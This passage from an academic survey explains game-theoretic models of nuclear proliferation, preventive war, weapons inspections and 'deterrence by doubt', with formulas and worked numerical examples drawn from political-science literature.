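The longer horizon makes B much harder to deter. B pays k once and gains Δ in every later period, so A must detect programmes often enough that

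(1 − ps)δΔ ≤ (1 − δ)k.

With the earlier figures, the necessary detection rate rises from 82.5% to 99.1%. If the detection rate were 50% and an attack held B back for ten periods, A would attack 98% of the time after seeing nothing, and more than 99% of its wars would be mistaken. The percentages in the two-period example depend too heavily on how long the weapon's benefits last to serve as estimates for real states.

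The longer game also allows something that the short one rules out. A can give B a larger share in every period for as long as it finds no evidence of a programme. B will accept this and refrain from arming if the increase is at least

[(1 − ps)δΔ − (1 − δ)k]/[ps + (1 − ps)δ].

A will pay no more than

δ(1 − δ)c/(1 − δ^(N+1)),

which is roughly the cost of a war spread over the time for which it would disarm B. If B's minimum is above A's maximum, the deal fails and the states return to unpredictable arming and attack.

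Suppose war and the programme both cost more, with c = 0.4 and k = 0.3, while Δ is again 0.3, δ is 0.8 and ps is 0.2. B then wants an extra 0.16 per period. A will concede up to 0.18 if an attack would hold B back for only one period, so the states can agree. If an attack would hold B back for two periods, A will concede only 0.13, which is too little for a deal.

| Periods for which an attack stops B from arming (N) | B arms | War | Share of wars that are mistaken |
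|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never, because A pays it not to | none | none |
| 2 | 35% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 17% | 70% | 82% |
| 10 | 13% | 70% | 86% |

(The chances of arming and of war apply to any period in which B is free to start a programme.)

More effective attacks thus do harm in two ways here. They make A less willing to compensate B for restraint, and once the deal has failed, they make B arm less often while A keeps attacking at nearly the same rate. A state with excellent strike forces and poor intelligence would be the most prone to mistaken wars.

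If an attack achieves too little and detection is poor, A may also give up on prevention. B then arms, and A accepts the loss of its advantage.

Greater patience does not guarantee a deal, because a more patient B puts more value on having the weapon permanently and so demands more to give it up. As δ approaches 1, the condition for a deal becomes approximately (1 − ps)Δ ≤ c/(N + 1). With a shift of 0.3, a war loss of 0.1 and a 50% chance of detection, the deal fails no matter how patient the states are. But Debs and Monteiro consider only deals in which A offers the same share every period, so a more elaborate arrangement might succeed.

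### Paying B not to arm

William Spaniel, a political scientist, thinks the debate over the model gave too little attention to such deals. Even if B armed, it would get only a share of the stake. If A offers B that share in advance, B gains nothing by building the weapon, so its promise not to build is believable even when A cannot see what B is doing. A can offer slightly less because B saves the cost of the programme. War becomes a danger only when the offer needed to stop B from arming would leave A with less than it expects from fighting.

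The outcome depends on how much the weapon costs. When it is very expensive, B cannot credibly threaten to build it, so A need not concede anything. When it is very cheap, A would have to concede so much that it prefers to risk war. At intermediate costs, the two states can reach a deal, and B does better than it would if the weapon were cheaper.

Spaniel sees this as the main use of weapons inspections. The best sites for building a bomb are also the cheapest, and inspectors make them unusable. In the last example, with N = 2, raising k from 0.3 to 0.41 lowers B's minimum to 0.13, which A is just willing to concede. B then receives 0.13 more per period than it would have averaged by gambling on a secret programme, so it has reason to welcome inspections that make its weapon more expensive.

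In their reply, Debs and Monteiro agreed that bargaining over the programme itself deserves more work. In their own model, inspections work by informing A. If inspectors are likely enough to catch B, the threat of attack deters it, and A need not act on ambiguous evidence. The two accounts are compatible, since a higher ps and a higher k both reduce the concession that B requires. Spaniel also accepts that the threat of attack would deter B from arming if A could see everything, so his argument does not contradict their basic claim that a war of this kind requires imperfect information.

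### Wrong beliefs and false alarms

David Lake, who had explained the 2003 Iraq war as a commitment problem, wrote on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that the model converts the problem into one of information. But the model requires both a commitment problem and an information problem. A has reason to fear a hidden programme only if B cannot bind itself not to arm, and B's inability to do so is harmless if A can see every programme.

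Lake's other doubt is harder to answer. He argued that in 2003 the American government was convinced, rather than merely suspicious, that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction. In the model, A is certain only when it has real evidence, and then it is always right. It starts mistaken wars only when it is uncertain and takes a sensible gamble. Being sure of something false is a different kind of error, and the formulas do not show how often it occurs.

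The difficulty arises partly because A's intelligence in this model can miss a programme but never report one that does not exist. In *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017) allow both kinds of error. A receives a report that B either is or is not close to a bomb, and the report is wrong equally often in each case. B can prove its innocence by opening its sites, but A does not know how much this would harm B. For some governments, the loss of face at home or abroad would be worse than an attack.

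In this model, too, poor intelligence makes A more aggressive. But Jelnov and colleagues find that less reliable intelligence never makes B less likely to build the bomb, and over a wide range makes it more likely. In Debs and Monteiro's game, by contrast, worse detection makes B arm less often once ps is below the threshold. False alarms probably explain much of the difference. When an alarm may be false, A can hesitate to attack even after receiving one. If its intelligence is accurate, A stays in doubt after an alarm only if B rarely builds, because if B built more often, A would be confident enough to attack.

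Even when B has not built a bomb and A's intelligence correctly reports this, there is a positive probability that B refuses to open its sites and A attacks. A cannot tell that the report is correct, and an innocent government will refuse inspections, just as a guilty one would, if it finds them intolerable.

Better information about something other than the weapon can even raise the risk of war. *Arms Races and War* (Balsgaard 2016) includes a model, written with Thomas Jensen, in which A does not know how willing B is to fight. A receives an imperfect signal about this and then makes B a final offer. Complete information would bring peace, but a partial improvement in the signal sometimes makes war more likely. Debs and Monteiro's more favourable result for intelligence therefore applies to information about whether B is arming, but not to information about B's willingness to fight.

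## Watching a weapons programme and choosing when to act

A state can be certain that its rival has a weapons programme and still not know whether the weapon is one year away or ten. In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe ask how long A should wait in that position. Coe (2012) gives an early version of the model, written with Bas, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*. In both versions, A knows that B wants the weapon but is unsure how close B is to getting it.

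### A programme in two stages

B has to complete two steps to get the weapon, for instance making enough fissile material and then building a bomb that works. If B works on the programme for a period, it completes the first step with probability ε. After that, it gets the weapon with probability λ per period. B may also complete both steps in a single period, with probability ελ. At the start of each later period, A learns with probability σ how far B has got, and otherwise learns nothing. If B gets the weapon, A finds out at once, for example because B tests it.

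In each period A either attacks or proposes a division of the stake. If B rejects the proposal, the two states fight.

Unless the states have made a deal, B always keeps working on the weapon. A responds only to the stage B has reached, so it does not reward B for stopping or punish it for continuing. The programme also costs B nothing. Reaching the second stage exposes B to attack, but B must pass through it to get the weapon, and delay would not make it any shorter or safer. B also has little to lose from a war except its chance of getting the weapon, because A would offer it little more than its war value anyway.

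Because B hopes to get the weapon, it will accept little or nothing while the programme runs. In the earlier example, the weapon cuts A's chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.5, war costs each side 0.05 per period and δ is 0.95. If ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.3, A can keep the whole stake during the programme and B will still prefer this to fighting.

### How A's suspicion grows

Of 100 such programmes that start in the first stage, 80 will still be there after one period. The other 20 will have completed that stage, and 6 of those will have gone on to produce a weapon, which A would have noticed. So if A has heard nothing, the probability that B is in the second stage is 14/94, or 15%. After two periods without news it is 25%, and after three it is 32%.

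After i periods without news, the probability is

X/[(1 − ε)^i + X], where X is the sum of ε(1 − ε)^(i−j)(1 − λ)^j for j from 1 to i.

This formula does not include σ, the quality of A's intelligence. A is equally likely to learn B's stage whether it is the first or the second, so a lack of news is not evidence of either. A becomes more suspicious because B has had more time to advance, but if B had reached the second stage long ago, it would probably have a weapon by now.

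If the second stage is easier than the first, these two considerations eventually balance. In the example, A's belief levels off near 58%. If the second stage is at least as hard as the first (ε ≥ λ), the belief approaches certainty instead, because B has probably completed the first stage and got stuck at the second. With ε = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, the belief is 77% after five periods without news and 94% after ten.

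### When A attacks

If A learns that B is in the second stage, it faces the choice analysed in Bas and Coe's 2012 model, with λ as the chance that the weapon arrives in the next period. If λ is below the threshold λ*, A will tolerate even a programme it knows to be advanced, and therefore a less advanced one too. There is then no war, and B eventually gets the weapon.

When λ is above the threshold, A attacks when it learns that B is in the second stage, or after some number of periods without news. News that B is still in the first stage resets the count. How long A waits depends heavily on the cost of war. At a cost of 0.05 to each side, A accepts a risk of up to about 6.6% per period. The risk in the first period is 6%, so A waits. After one period without news, the risk rises to 9.6% and A attacks. At a cost of 0.12, A accepts a risk of up to 28%. Without news the risk never rises above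 20%, so A attacks only if it learns that B has reached the second stage.

The same two states, following the same strategies, can therefore reach very different outcomes. B may succeed before A expects it, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. A may discover that B is close to getting the weapon and attack, as Coe suggests Israel did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A may attack on suspicion alone, or it may come close to war and then learn that B has made little progress. Coe thinks the American crises with Iraq in the 1990s fit this last pattern. He concludes that much of the variation in such disputes over time, and possibly between countries, is due to luck.

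A war on suspicion can be mistaken because A attacks while B is still in the first stage, when A would have done better to wait. This differs from Debs and Monteiro's sense of a mistaken war, because B is in fact trying to build the weapon.

Coe argues that adding more stages would not change this result. Occasional false reports about the stage would not change it either, although A might then want more than one alarming report before attacking, and more of its wars would be mistaken.

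### Why better monitoring can help B

Suppose first that A never attacks without news. B is then sure to reach the second stage eventually, where it has to get the weapon before A finds out. In each period B succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, A detects it with probability σ. B's chance of winning this race is

λ/(λ + σ − λσ).

With λ = 0.3, this is 59% if σ is 0.3 and 42% if σ is 0.6. It is also an upper bound on B's chance when A attacks on suspicion, since those attacks can only end B's programme early. Better monitoring lowers the bound.

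But monitoring can also protect B. If A is about to attack on suspicion and then learns that B is still in the first stage, A waits and B can go on working. When A has little patience, this protection matters more than the greater risk of discovery in the second stage. The table shows both effects for ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, holding A's patience fixed.

| Periods without news before A attacks | B gets the weapon, σ = 0.3 | B gets the weapon, σ = 0.6 | Mistaken war, σ = 0.3 | Mistaken war, σ = 0.6 |
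|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 12% | 74% | 62% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 31% | 35% | 32% | 10% |
| 4 | 41% | 39% | 19% | 3% |
| 5 | 48% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| A never attacks without news | 59% | 42% | none | none |

When war costs each side 0.05 (first row), doubling σ makes B about 50% more likely to get the weapon. The same improvement makes B less likely to get it when war costs each side 0.12 (last row).

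Better monitoring usually makes A more patient, because useful news is more likely to arrive, and this gives B still more time. The appendix to *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* shows by simulation that better monitoring can favour B when σ and A's patience both start low. Otherwise, it generally makes B less likely to succeed and war more likely.

### Why slowing a programme can help B

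Export controls, sabotage and limits on foreign help are meant to make a weapon harder to build. A small delay leaves A's behaviour unchanged and lowers B's chance of succeeding before an attack, as supporters of these measures hope. A larger delay can lead A to wait longer before attacking, and the extra time may help B more than the slower progress hurts it.

In the next table only the difficulty of the first stage changes. λ and σ are both 0.3, and war costs each side 0.05.

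| Chance per period of clearing the first stage (ε) | Periods without news before A attacks | B gets the weapon | Mistaken war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | A attacks at the outset | never | 100% |
| 20% | 1 | 8% | 74% |
| 15% | 1 | 6% | 80% |
| 12% | 3 | 23% | 49% |
| 10% | 6 | 44% | 20% |

If B's chance of clearing the first stage falls from 20% to 10%, B becomes more than five times as likely to end up with the weapon.

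Slowing the second stage can have an even stronger effect. Suppose war costs each side 0.12, so that A attacks a known second-stage programme only if λ is above 28%. If λ is 30%, A attacks when it detects such a programme, and B gets the weapon 59% of the time. If sabotage lowers λ to 25%, A no longer attacks, and B is certain to get the weapon eventually.

One exception is when B is slow at both stages, and about equally slow at each. Speeding up the second stage can then make A more patient. If B had reached this faster stage, it would probably have the weapon already, so A takes the lack of a weapon as a sign that B is still in the first stage.

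Anything that makes the weapon less damaging to A, such as missile defence, works much like a delay. If the coming shift in power is smaller, A has less reason to attack, so B has more time and war becomes less likely.

Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* describes A in these examples as complacent. That is a little unfair, because A relaxes only when waiting has become more worthwhile. As ε falls from 25% to 10% in the table, the value of A's position rises from 15.0 to 15.4, even though B becomes much more likely to get the weapon. A government that cares only about its own bargaining position should still welcome the delay, but B's neighbours, or anyone who wants fewer nuclear states for other reasons, might not.

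This probably explains an apparent change of mind. In 2012 Coe called better intelligence "an unalloyed good" for the United States, but *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016) warns in its abstract that it may encourage proliferation. Both can be true, because better intelligence can leave the United States better off even if the weapon spreads more often.

### Two views of what intelligence does

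Better detection makes war less likely and eventually impossible in Debs and Monteiro's game, but it can make war more likely in Bas and Coe's. If war costs each side 0.12, doubling σ from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the probability of war from 41% to 58%. Even if A learned B's stage in every period, B would still get the weapon 30% of the time by clearing the second hurdle before A could react. The other 70% of cases would end in war.

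In both models, better intelligence reduces mistaken wars, and over some range it makes B more likely to get the weapon.

Much of the disagreement arises because B pays for its programme in Debs and Monteiro's model but not in Bas and Coe's. In both models, an attack does little to B beyond ending its programme, because A's peaceful offers already leave B with close to what it would expect from war. In Debs and Monteiro's model, B is deterred by the prospect of paying for a programme that A then destroys. If the programme were free, only perfect detection would deter B. In Bas and Coe's model, where it is free, B carries on however good A's intelligence is. Coe reports that the results stay qualitatively the same if B has to pay, though he presumably has in mind a programme that is still worth its cost. The expense also makes war more likely when no deal is possible, because peace then wastes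 money too.

The models also differ in what A can learn. In Debs and Monteiro's game, A's intelligence can show that B is pursuing weapons but can't show that it isn't. In Bas and Coe's model, A can learn that B has made little progress, which benefits both states and gives B more time.

Coe also objects that models like Debs and Monteiro's generate uncertainty by having states randomize, which he considers "of uncertain empirical plausibility". In his own model, A is uncertain because research is unpredictable. The objection has some force when a government has committed itself to a weapon and the only question is how soon it will succeed. But Bas and Coe's assumption that B always continues is just as doubtful when a government is still deciding whether the weapon is worth the money, and Debs and Monteiro's model seems the better guide to that decision.

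### Deals early and late

All of this changes if A can respond to B's efforts as well as its progress. In a deal, B stops work in return for a larger share from A. The deal ends if A catches B cheating.

Coe shows that no such deal is possible unless going without one would destroy something of value. If A would tolerate the programme, nothing is destroyed without a deal, so A can give B more only by keeping less for itself. There may well be a deal that would keep B from arming and that A would prefer to war, but A does better by offering less and letting B get the weapon.

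Suppose A knows that B is in the second stage and would attack if there were no deal. Let τ be the chance per period that A detects cheating. Because the programme is free, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring cheating simplifies to

[λ + τ(1 − λ)](cA + cB) ≥ λ × (the fall in A's chance of winning).

With λ = 0.3 and a shift of 0.3, A must detect cheating with a probability of at least 86% if war costs each side 0.05, but only 11% if it costs 0.12. At 0.13 the deal fails, because A would no longer attack and so has no reason to reward B. Lowering A's cost of war can therefore make a deal possible by making A's threat credible, or prevent one by shrinking the saving from peace that A can use to reward B.

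In *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018), Bas and Coe find that deals come early or late in a programme, but not in between. In their account, A enforces an early deal with milder measures such as sanctions, and a late one with the threat of immediate conflict. They report support for these predictions in the historical record of deals over nuclear programmes.

A simple calculation produces the same pattern. It uses B's chance of getting the weapon in each period to represent how advanced B's programme is. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.12, and A detects cheating half the time. When A is not willing to attack, it imposes sanctions until B gets the weapon, which reduce B's payoff by 0.04 per period and A's by 0.02. The table shows B's share per period under a deal.

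| B's chance of success per period | A's response without a deal | Smallest share B needs | Largest share A would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Sanctions | 0.185 | 0.195 |
| 20% | Sanctions | 0.322 | 0.305 |
| 30% | War | 0.218 | 0.320 |

At 5%, the weapon is so far off that B will give up the programme for slightly more than it expects to gain by continuing under sanctions. At 20%, B expects to have the weapon soon and knows that A will not attack, so it wants more than A is willing to give. At 30%, the alternative to a deal is war, so B will settle for less than at 20%. It still wants more than at 5%, because cheating would be more likely to succeed.

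To stop B from holding out for the more generous late deal, A could threaten to attack an advanced programme instead of bargaining over it. Coe explains that B may not believe this threat, because once the programme is advanced, a deal is better for both states than war. A has to punish cheating on the late deal, because otherwise B would cheat again and no deal would hold. But the late deal would hold whether or not A had punished B for breaking an earlier one, so A has little reason to carry out its threat to attack. Coe suggests that A might do so anyway to influence other states considering their own programmes.

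In Bas and Coe's account, therefore, progress toward a weapon is valuable even to a state that never finishes one. Carnegie Endowment (2018) puts more weight on outside pressure, and says that a government in technical or diplomatic trouble may offer to give up its programme to avoid conflict or get relief from sanctions. A former spokesman for Iran's negotiators described the country's approach in 2003 in similar terms. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because A rewards restraint only when it would otherwise do something damaging.

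### How much inspectors can safely see

Coe and Vaynman treat the danger that inspections pose to B as a second commitment problem, because A cannot credibly promise not to use what its inspectors learn. An agreement must therefore let A see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that A would rather exploit B's weaknesses than keep to the agreement.

If A breaks the deal, it can take the whole stake for one period and then attack while B is still exposed. B can break it by shutting the inspectors out and starting to arm. For the deal to hold, each state must value it at least as much as breaking it. In the earlier example, with war costs of 0.05 each, δ = 0.95 and a programme that costs almost nothing, this condition limits how far inspections can raise A's chance of winning a war above the 0.80 it has without them.

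| B's chance of success per period if it cheats | A must detect cheating with a probability of at least | With inspections, A's chance of winning can be at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 0.87 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.84 |
| 30% | 86% | 0.81 |

So a faster programme not only requires better monitoring but also reduces how much B can afford to reveal.

How severe the problem is depends on what A has to inspect. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material with a ban on turning it into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are usually large, few and hard to disguise. B can turn the material into a weapon quickly at almost any military base, and can pass the work off as testing conventional explosives. A late deal, made once B already has the fissile material, therefore probably requires A to inspect more sites, and more sensitive ones, than a deal made a few years earlier.

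How much a government has to hide from inspectors also depends on who runs the site. Inspectors at a civilian plant in a country with a free press are unlikely to learn much that is both secret and useful in a war. A secretive government whose army runs the plant has far more to hide, including matters unrelated to the weapon, such as corruption or discontent among its officers.

Sometimes A can avoid the problem by watching from outside. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but reached an agreement in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which ended in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by then allowed each side to count the other's missiles without entering its territory. A neutral inspector that reported only whether B was complying would also work in principle, but both states would have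 to trust it to be impartial and to keep everything else secret.

Satellites alone could not verify the 1987 treaty eliminating land-based intermediate-range missiles, because the missiles were small and travelled on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, since it would have given Soviet inspectors access to stealth technology and other secrets. In the second round, the Americans asked for access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both governments knew this would miss some violations but judged it good enough to deter cheating.

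## Leaving others unsure whether one has the weapon

A state may refuse inspections to protect military secrets or to finish a weapons programme. It may also refuse when it has nothing to hide, because a rival that suspects it of having the weapon may not dare to attack. An Iraqi general called this "deterrence by doubt", and writers on the subject usually cite Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Israel as examples. Baliga and Sjöström's *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) finds that the stronger state is sometimes better off without inspections, because the weaker state then has less reason to arm.

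### The players and the order of moves

In the model, A is a big power that already has the weapon, and B is a small power that can pay k for a weapons programme that succeeds with probability s. A cannot see whether B has invested or succeeded. Inspectors can always tell whether B is armed, but B decides whether to let them in. Inspections cost B almost nothing, so B refuses them only for strategic reasons.

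Inspectors cannot discover B's intentions. B is most likely "normal", but there is a small probability that it is what Baliga and Sjöström call "crazy". A crazy B is still rational, but it values the weapon more in peacetime than a normal B does and is more dangerous to A, for instance because it may share the weapon with terrorists.

A also has private information about a, its gain from attacking an unarmed B. If A attacks and B turns out to be armed, A loses an extra e. Leaving an armed B alone harms A by d, which is larger if B is crazy. An attack harms B by h, but having the weapon reduces this harm by g.

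| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets a − e, B gets g − h | A gets a, B gets −h |
| A holds back | A gets −d, B gets 0 (slightly more if crazy) | Both get 0 |

B also pays k if it invests. Since g is smaller than h, an attack always leaves B worse off.

State A is one of three types, depending on its value of a. A dove has a negative a and does not want to attack an unarmed state. A hawk gains so much from attacking that it would do so even if it knew B was armed. An opportunist would attack an unarmed B, but would attack an armed B only if it thought B was crazy.

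A moves first by sending B a non-binding message, which does not reduce A's payoff. B then decides whether to invest in a weapons programme, learns whether it worked, and admits or refuses inspectors. Finally, A decides whether to attack.

### Why doubt can replace weapons

This example leaves out the message at first. Suppose A loses an extra 10 if it fights an armed B. B is crazy with probability 10% and otherwise normal. If A leaves an armed B alone, A loses 4 if B is normal and 24 if B is crazy. A is a dove with probability 50%, an opportunist with probability 40% and a hawk with probability 10%. A dove is so averse to war that it would never attack. For an opportunist, a is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. If A attacks, B loses 12 without the weapon and 2 with it. The programme lowers B's payoff by 2.1 and works half the time.

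If inspections are compulsory, hawks and opportunists attack an unarmed B, so its chance of being attacked is 50%. Only hawks attack an armed B, which lowers the chance to 10%. B expects to lose 6 if it does not invest and 5.2 if it does. It therefore always invests and ends up armed half the time.

Without inspections, A has to make the same decision whether B is armed or not. A weapon that A cannot see does not prevent an attack and only reduces the damage from one. Investing is then worth s × g × (the chance of attack) to a normal B, so B is indifferent when the chance of attack is

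k/(s × g) = 2.1/(0.5 × 10) = 42%.

This happens when hawks attack along with every opportunist whose a is above 0.8. An A whose a is exactly 0.8 must be indifferent between attacking and holding back, and it is if B has a 30% chance of being armed (5% armed and crazy, 25% armed and normal). Attacking then gives A an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.2, and holding back gives it −(0.05 × 24 + 0.25 × 4) = −2.2. A crazy B always invests, so a normal B must invest 56% of the time for B to be armed 30% of the time.

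An unarmed B benefits from others' doubt about whether it is armed. If normal states never invested, most of that doubt would disappear and more opportunists would attack, which would make investing worthwhile again.

| | Compulsory inspections | No inspections |
|---|---|---|
| B is armed | 50% | 30% |
| A attacks an unarmed B | 25% | 29% |
| A attacks an armed B | 5% | 13% |
| Payoff to a dove | −3.0 | −2.2 |
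| Payoff to an opportunist with a = 0.8 | −2.6 | −2.2 |
| Payoff to a hawk with a = 4.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Payoff to a normal B | −5.2 | −5.0 |

In this example, every type of A prefers doubt, and so does a normal B. Hawks and doves would not use the inspectors' findings, so they only want B not to invest. Opportunists would use the findings, but here they value the lower risk of facing an armed B more.

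The result depends on the programme's cost. With these numbers, all of A's types prefer doubt if the programme costs between about 1.9 and 2.5. Below 1.9, some opportunists would rather have inspections, and below 1.5, doubt does not reduce investment. If the programme is expensive enough, a normal B would not arm even if A could see everything, so A has no reason to tolerate doubt.

Opportunists fear B's weapon, so an unarmed B has a reason to keep inspectors out. An armed B also stays silent, because A would take disclosure as a sign that B is crazy. In the example, every opportunist would then attack, and the chance of attack would rise from 42% to 50%. Baliga and Sjöström defend this inference by arguing that a crazy state gains more from being left alone with its weapon, and so has more to gain from a disclosure that might deter A. But the same game has another equilibrium in which armed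 states always reveal themselves, and the model does not determine which of the two will occur. Their argument therefore shows only that doubt can restrain the spread of weapons.

B randomizes in this equilibrium, so it is open to Coe's objection to models of this kind. Baliga and Sjöström answer that B need not randomize if A does not know what the programme would cost B. B then invests whenever the cost is below some limit, and A is just as uncertain. The assumption that B wants the weapon mainly for protection is more restrictive, because a government that wanted it for prestige would have to let others know it had the weapon.

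### The mistakes that doubt causes

In the example, doubt makes B less likely to be armed but raises the total chance of an attack from 30% to 42%. An outsider who cared more about preventing war than about limiting the number of armed states might therefore prefer inspections, even though both A and B prefer doubt.

Opportunists now make two kinds of mistake. In about 10% of cases, an opportunist attacks an armed B that it would have left alone after an inspection. In about 6%, one holds back from an unarmed B that it would have liked to attack. B suffers from the attacks and benefits from the restraint, so whether it prefers doubt depends on how much it loses from an attack. If B lost 20 instead of 12, and the weapon still saved it 10, a normal B would be better off with compulsory inspections, while every type of A would still prefer doubt.

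A power that wants only to destroy a dangerous weapon makes a mistake if it attacks an unarmed state, but an opportunist is looking for a weak target. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) uses a simpler model in which A may be greedy or fearful. A greedy A wants something B has, such as its natural resources, and attacks if B is probably unarmed. A fearful A wants peace but attacks if B probably has the weapon.

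This example compares how a greedy power and a fearful one respond to doubt about whether B is armed. The greedy power is the opportunist with a = 0.8. The fearful power loses 2 by attacking an unarmed B and another 4 if B is armed. Either power loses about 7.3 on average by leaving an armed B alone, because one in six armed states is crazy. The table shows what each power, in the role of A, gains by attacking instead of holding back.

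| A's belief that B is armed | Greedy A | Fearful A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | −2.00 |
| 10% | 0.53 | −1.67 |
| 30% | 0 | −1.00 |
| 45% | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 60% | −0.80 | 0 |
| 80% | −1.33 | 0.67 |
| 100% | −1.87 | 1.33 |

The greedy power attacks if it thinks the chance that B has the weapon is below 30%, and the fearful one attacks if it thinks the chance is above 60%. Between 30% and 60%, neither attacks. In the 2011 model, A can see how much B invests but not whether the programme worked, so B can invest just enough to have a 30% chance of success and then keep the result secret. If that investment is cheap enough, B makes it and A never attacks. Compulsory inspections would reveal the result, so a greedy A would attack if B was unarmed and a fearful A would attack if B was armed.

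Under this peace, the fearful power makes the mistake of leaving B alone even when B has the weapon and is dangerous. When it is 80% sure that B has the weapon, it attacks, and one time in five B turns out to be unarmed. If its threshold for attacking were 20% instead of 60%, no level of doubt would deter both kinds of attacker.

B can keep A unsure only if B does not know whether A is greedy or fearful. If B knew that A was greedy, it would show its weapon whenever it had one, and A would conclude from silence that B was unarmed. If B knew that A was fearful, it would admit inspectors whenever it was unarmed, and keeping them out would suggest that it had the weapon. Facing several powers at once can have the same effect as not knowing A's type. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, Hummel (2015) models a state with two adversaries, one inclined to attack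 if the state is weak and the other if it is becoming strong. In this model, whether ambiguity works depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

### How cheap talk can trigger inspections

If the programme in the original example costs 1.7 instead of 2.1, doubt reduces investment less, and a normal B invests in 85% of cases. Some opportunists would now accept a higher risk of B arming in return for knowing whether B had succeeded, but hawks and doves still prefer doubt. Baliga and Sjöström show that A can then use a message to get inspections only when they are most useful to A.

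A sends either a tough message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, or a conciliatory one. Opportunists for whom *a* is between 0.8 and 2 send the tough message, and everyone else sends the conciliatory one. Hawks send the same message as doves because they intend to attack anyway and would rather find B unarmed.

A tough message means that the sender will attack if B is unarmed and hold back if B is armed. The weapon is most valuable against such an opponent, so B always invests in it and shows it if the investment succeeds. After a conciliatory message, the sender will probably either attack or hold back whatever B does, and a secret weapon would not change its decision. A normal B then invests in 78% of cases and lets nobody in. Across both types of B, the chance of having the weapon is 40% after a conciliatory message and 50% after a tough one.

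Without the extra risk, the messages would mean nothing. If A could demand inspections without making B more likely to arm, every opportunist would do so, and hawks and doves would have no reason to send a different message. Because of the higher risk, A demands inspections only if it would use the information. A is indifferent between the two messages at a = 0.8 and a = 2, and the information is worth the risk between these values.

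No type of A does worse in this equilibrium than with compulsory inspections, because any type could send the tough message. But the equilibrium requires B to find the conciliatory message fairly reassuring. In this example it fails if hawks make up more than about a third of hawks and doves combined, because B would then have too much reason to suspect that a conciliatory message came from a hawk. Baliga and Sjöström expect hawks to be rare when the weapon is nuclear, since few leaders would attack a state known to have it.

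### When a state would choose inspections

Nearly every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. If keeping others unsure were as useful as these models suggest, more countries might have stayed out. Benson and Wen (2012), in *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity*, compared two games to try to explain why so many joined. In one game, A cannot see whether B has armed, and in the other it can. In both, A may attack, do nothing, or offer B a payment to verifiably give up the weapon.

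B is either "motivated" and values having the weapon at v even in peacetime, or "normal" and wants it only for use in a war. A loses w if a motivated B keeps the weapon, and nothing if a normal B does. Suppose B is equally likely to be either type, and A loses 0.3 by attacking if B is armed and 0.1 if B is unarmed. Suppose also that v is above 0.3, so A would lose more by buying out a motivated B than by fighting. As in Baliga and Sjöström's model, an attack always leaves B worse off.

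| Harm to A (w) | A cannot see whether B arms | A can see whether B arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | A motivated B arms and A tolerates it | Nobody arms and there is no war |
| 0.5 | A motivated B arms, a normal B sometimes does, and A sometimes attacks | Nobody arms and there is no war |
| 0.7 | Both types arm and A attacks | Nobody arms and there is no war |

In the last row everyone prefers inspections. Without them, a normal B arms only because it expects an attack, and A attacks because it cannot tell a normal B from a motivated one. Inspections let B prove it is unarmed, and A's threat to attack an armed state deters both types from arming. In the middle row a normal B also prefers inspections, but a motivated B may not if it values the weapon highly. In the first row a motivated B prefers doubt, because A lets it keep a weapon that inspections would force it to give up, while a normal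 B is indifferent.

Benson and Wen do find a case of deterrence by doubt that benefits both sides, or at least harms neither. In this example, it requires w to be between 0.3 and 0.4. A would lose 0.2 on average by attacking blindly, more than the expected harm of half of w, so it holds back. If A saw B arm, it would suspect a motivated type and might attack, and a normal B might then arm to protect itself. But the case also requires g − h to be greater than k, which means that B would rather fight with the weapon than live in peace without it. Baliga and Sjöström rule out this preference by assuming that g is less than h, and under that assumption the case cannot arise in Benson and Wen's game.

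The two models disagree mainly because they assume different motives for A. In Benson and Wen's game, attacking an unarmed B always leaves A worse off, so B is safe if it proves it is unarmed. In Baliga and Sjöström's, an opportunistic A may attack B because of that proof. A state should therefore welcome inspections if it mainly fears being mistaken for a threat, and avoid them if it fears looking like an easy target.

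Benson and Wen conclude that deterrence by doubt is rare because it occurs in only a small part of the range of cases they consider. But the size of that part does not show how many real states fall inside it, which weakens their inference. Their conclusion is more convincing for the many governments with no predatory neighbour.

Payments give B another reason to accept inspections. Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, had concluded that an ambiguous programme helps a state extract concessions. When they added the game with inspections, they found that A is at least as likely to pay when it can see whether B has armed. If v is 0.2 and w is 0.7, A always pays B 0.2 with inspections, but without them it sometimes pays and sometimes attacks. B prefers the certain payment if v is greater than g − h, which is always true when an attack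 leaves B worse off.

In that example, though, both types build the weapon just to sell it, because A makes its offer only after B has decided whether to arm. Spaniel's model avoids this waste by having A give B benefits in advance. The treaty also offers its benefits, civilian nuclear technology, in advance. Benson and Wen cite the $114 million that the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation department spent in 2010.

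### Hiding a programme and advertising doubt

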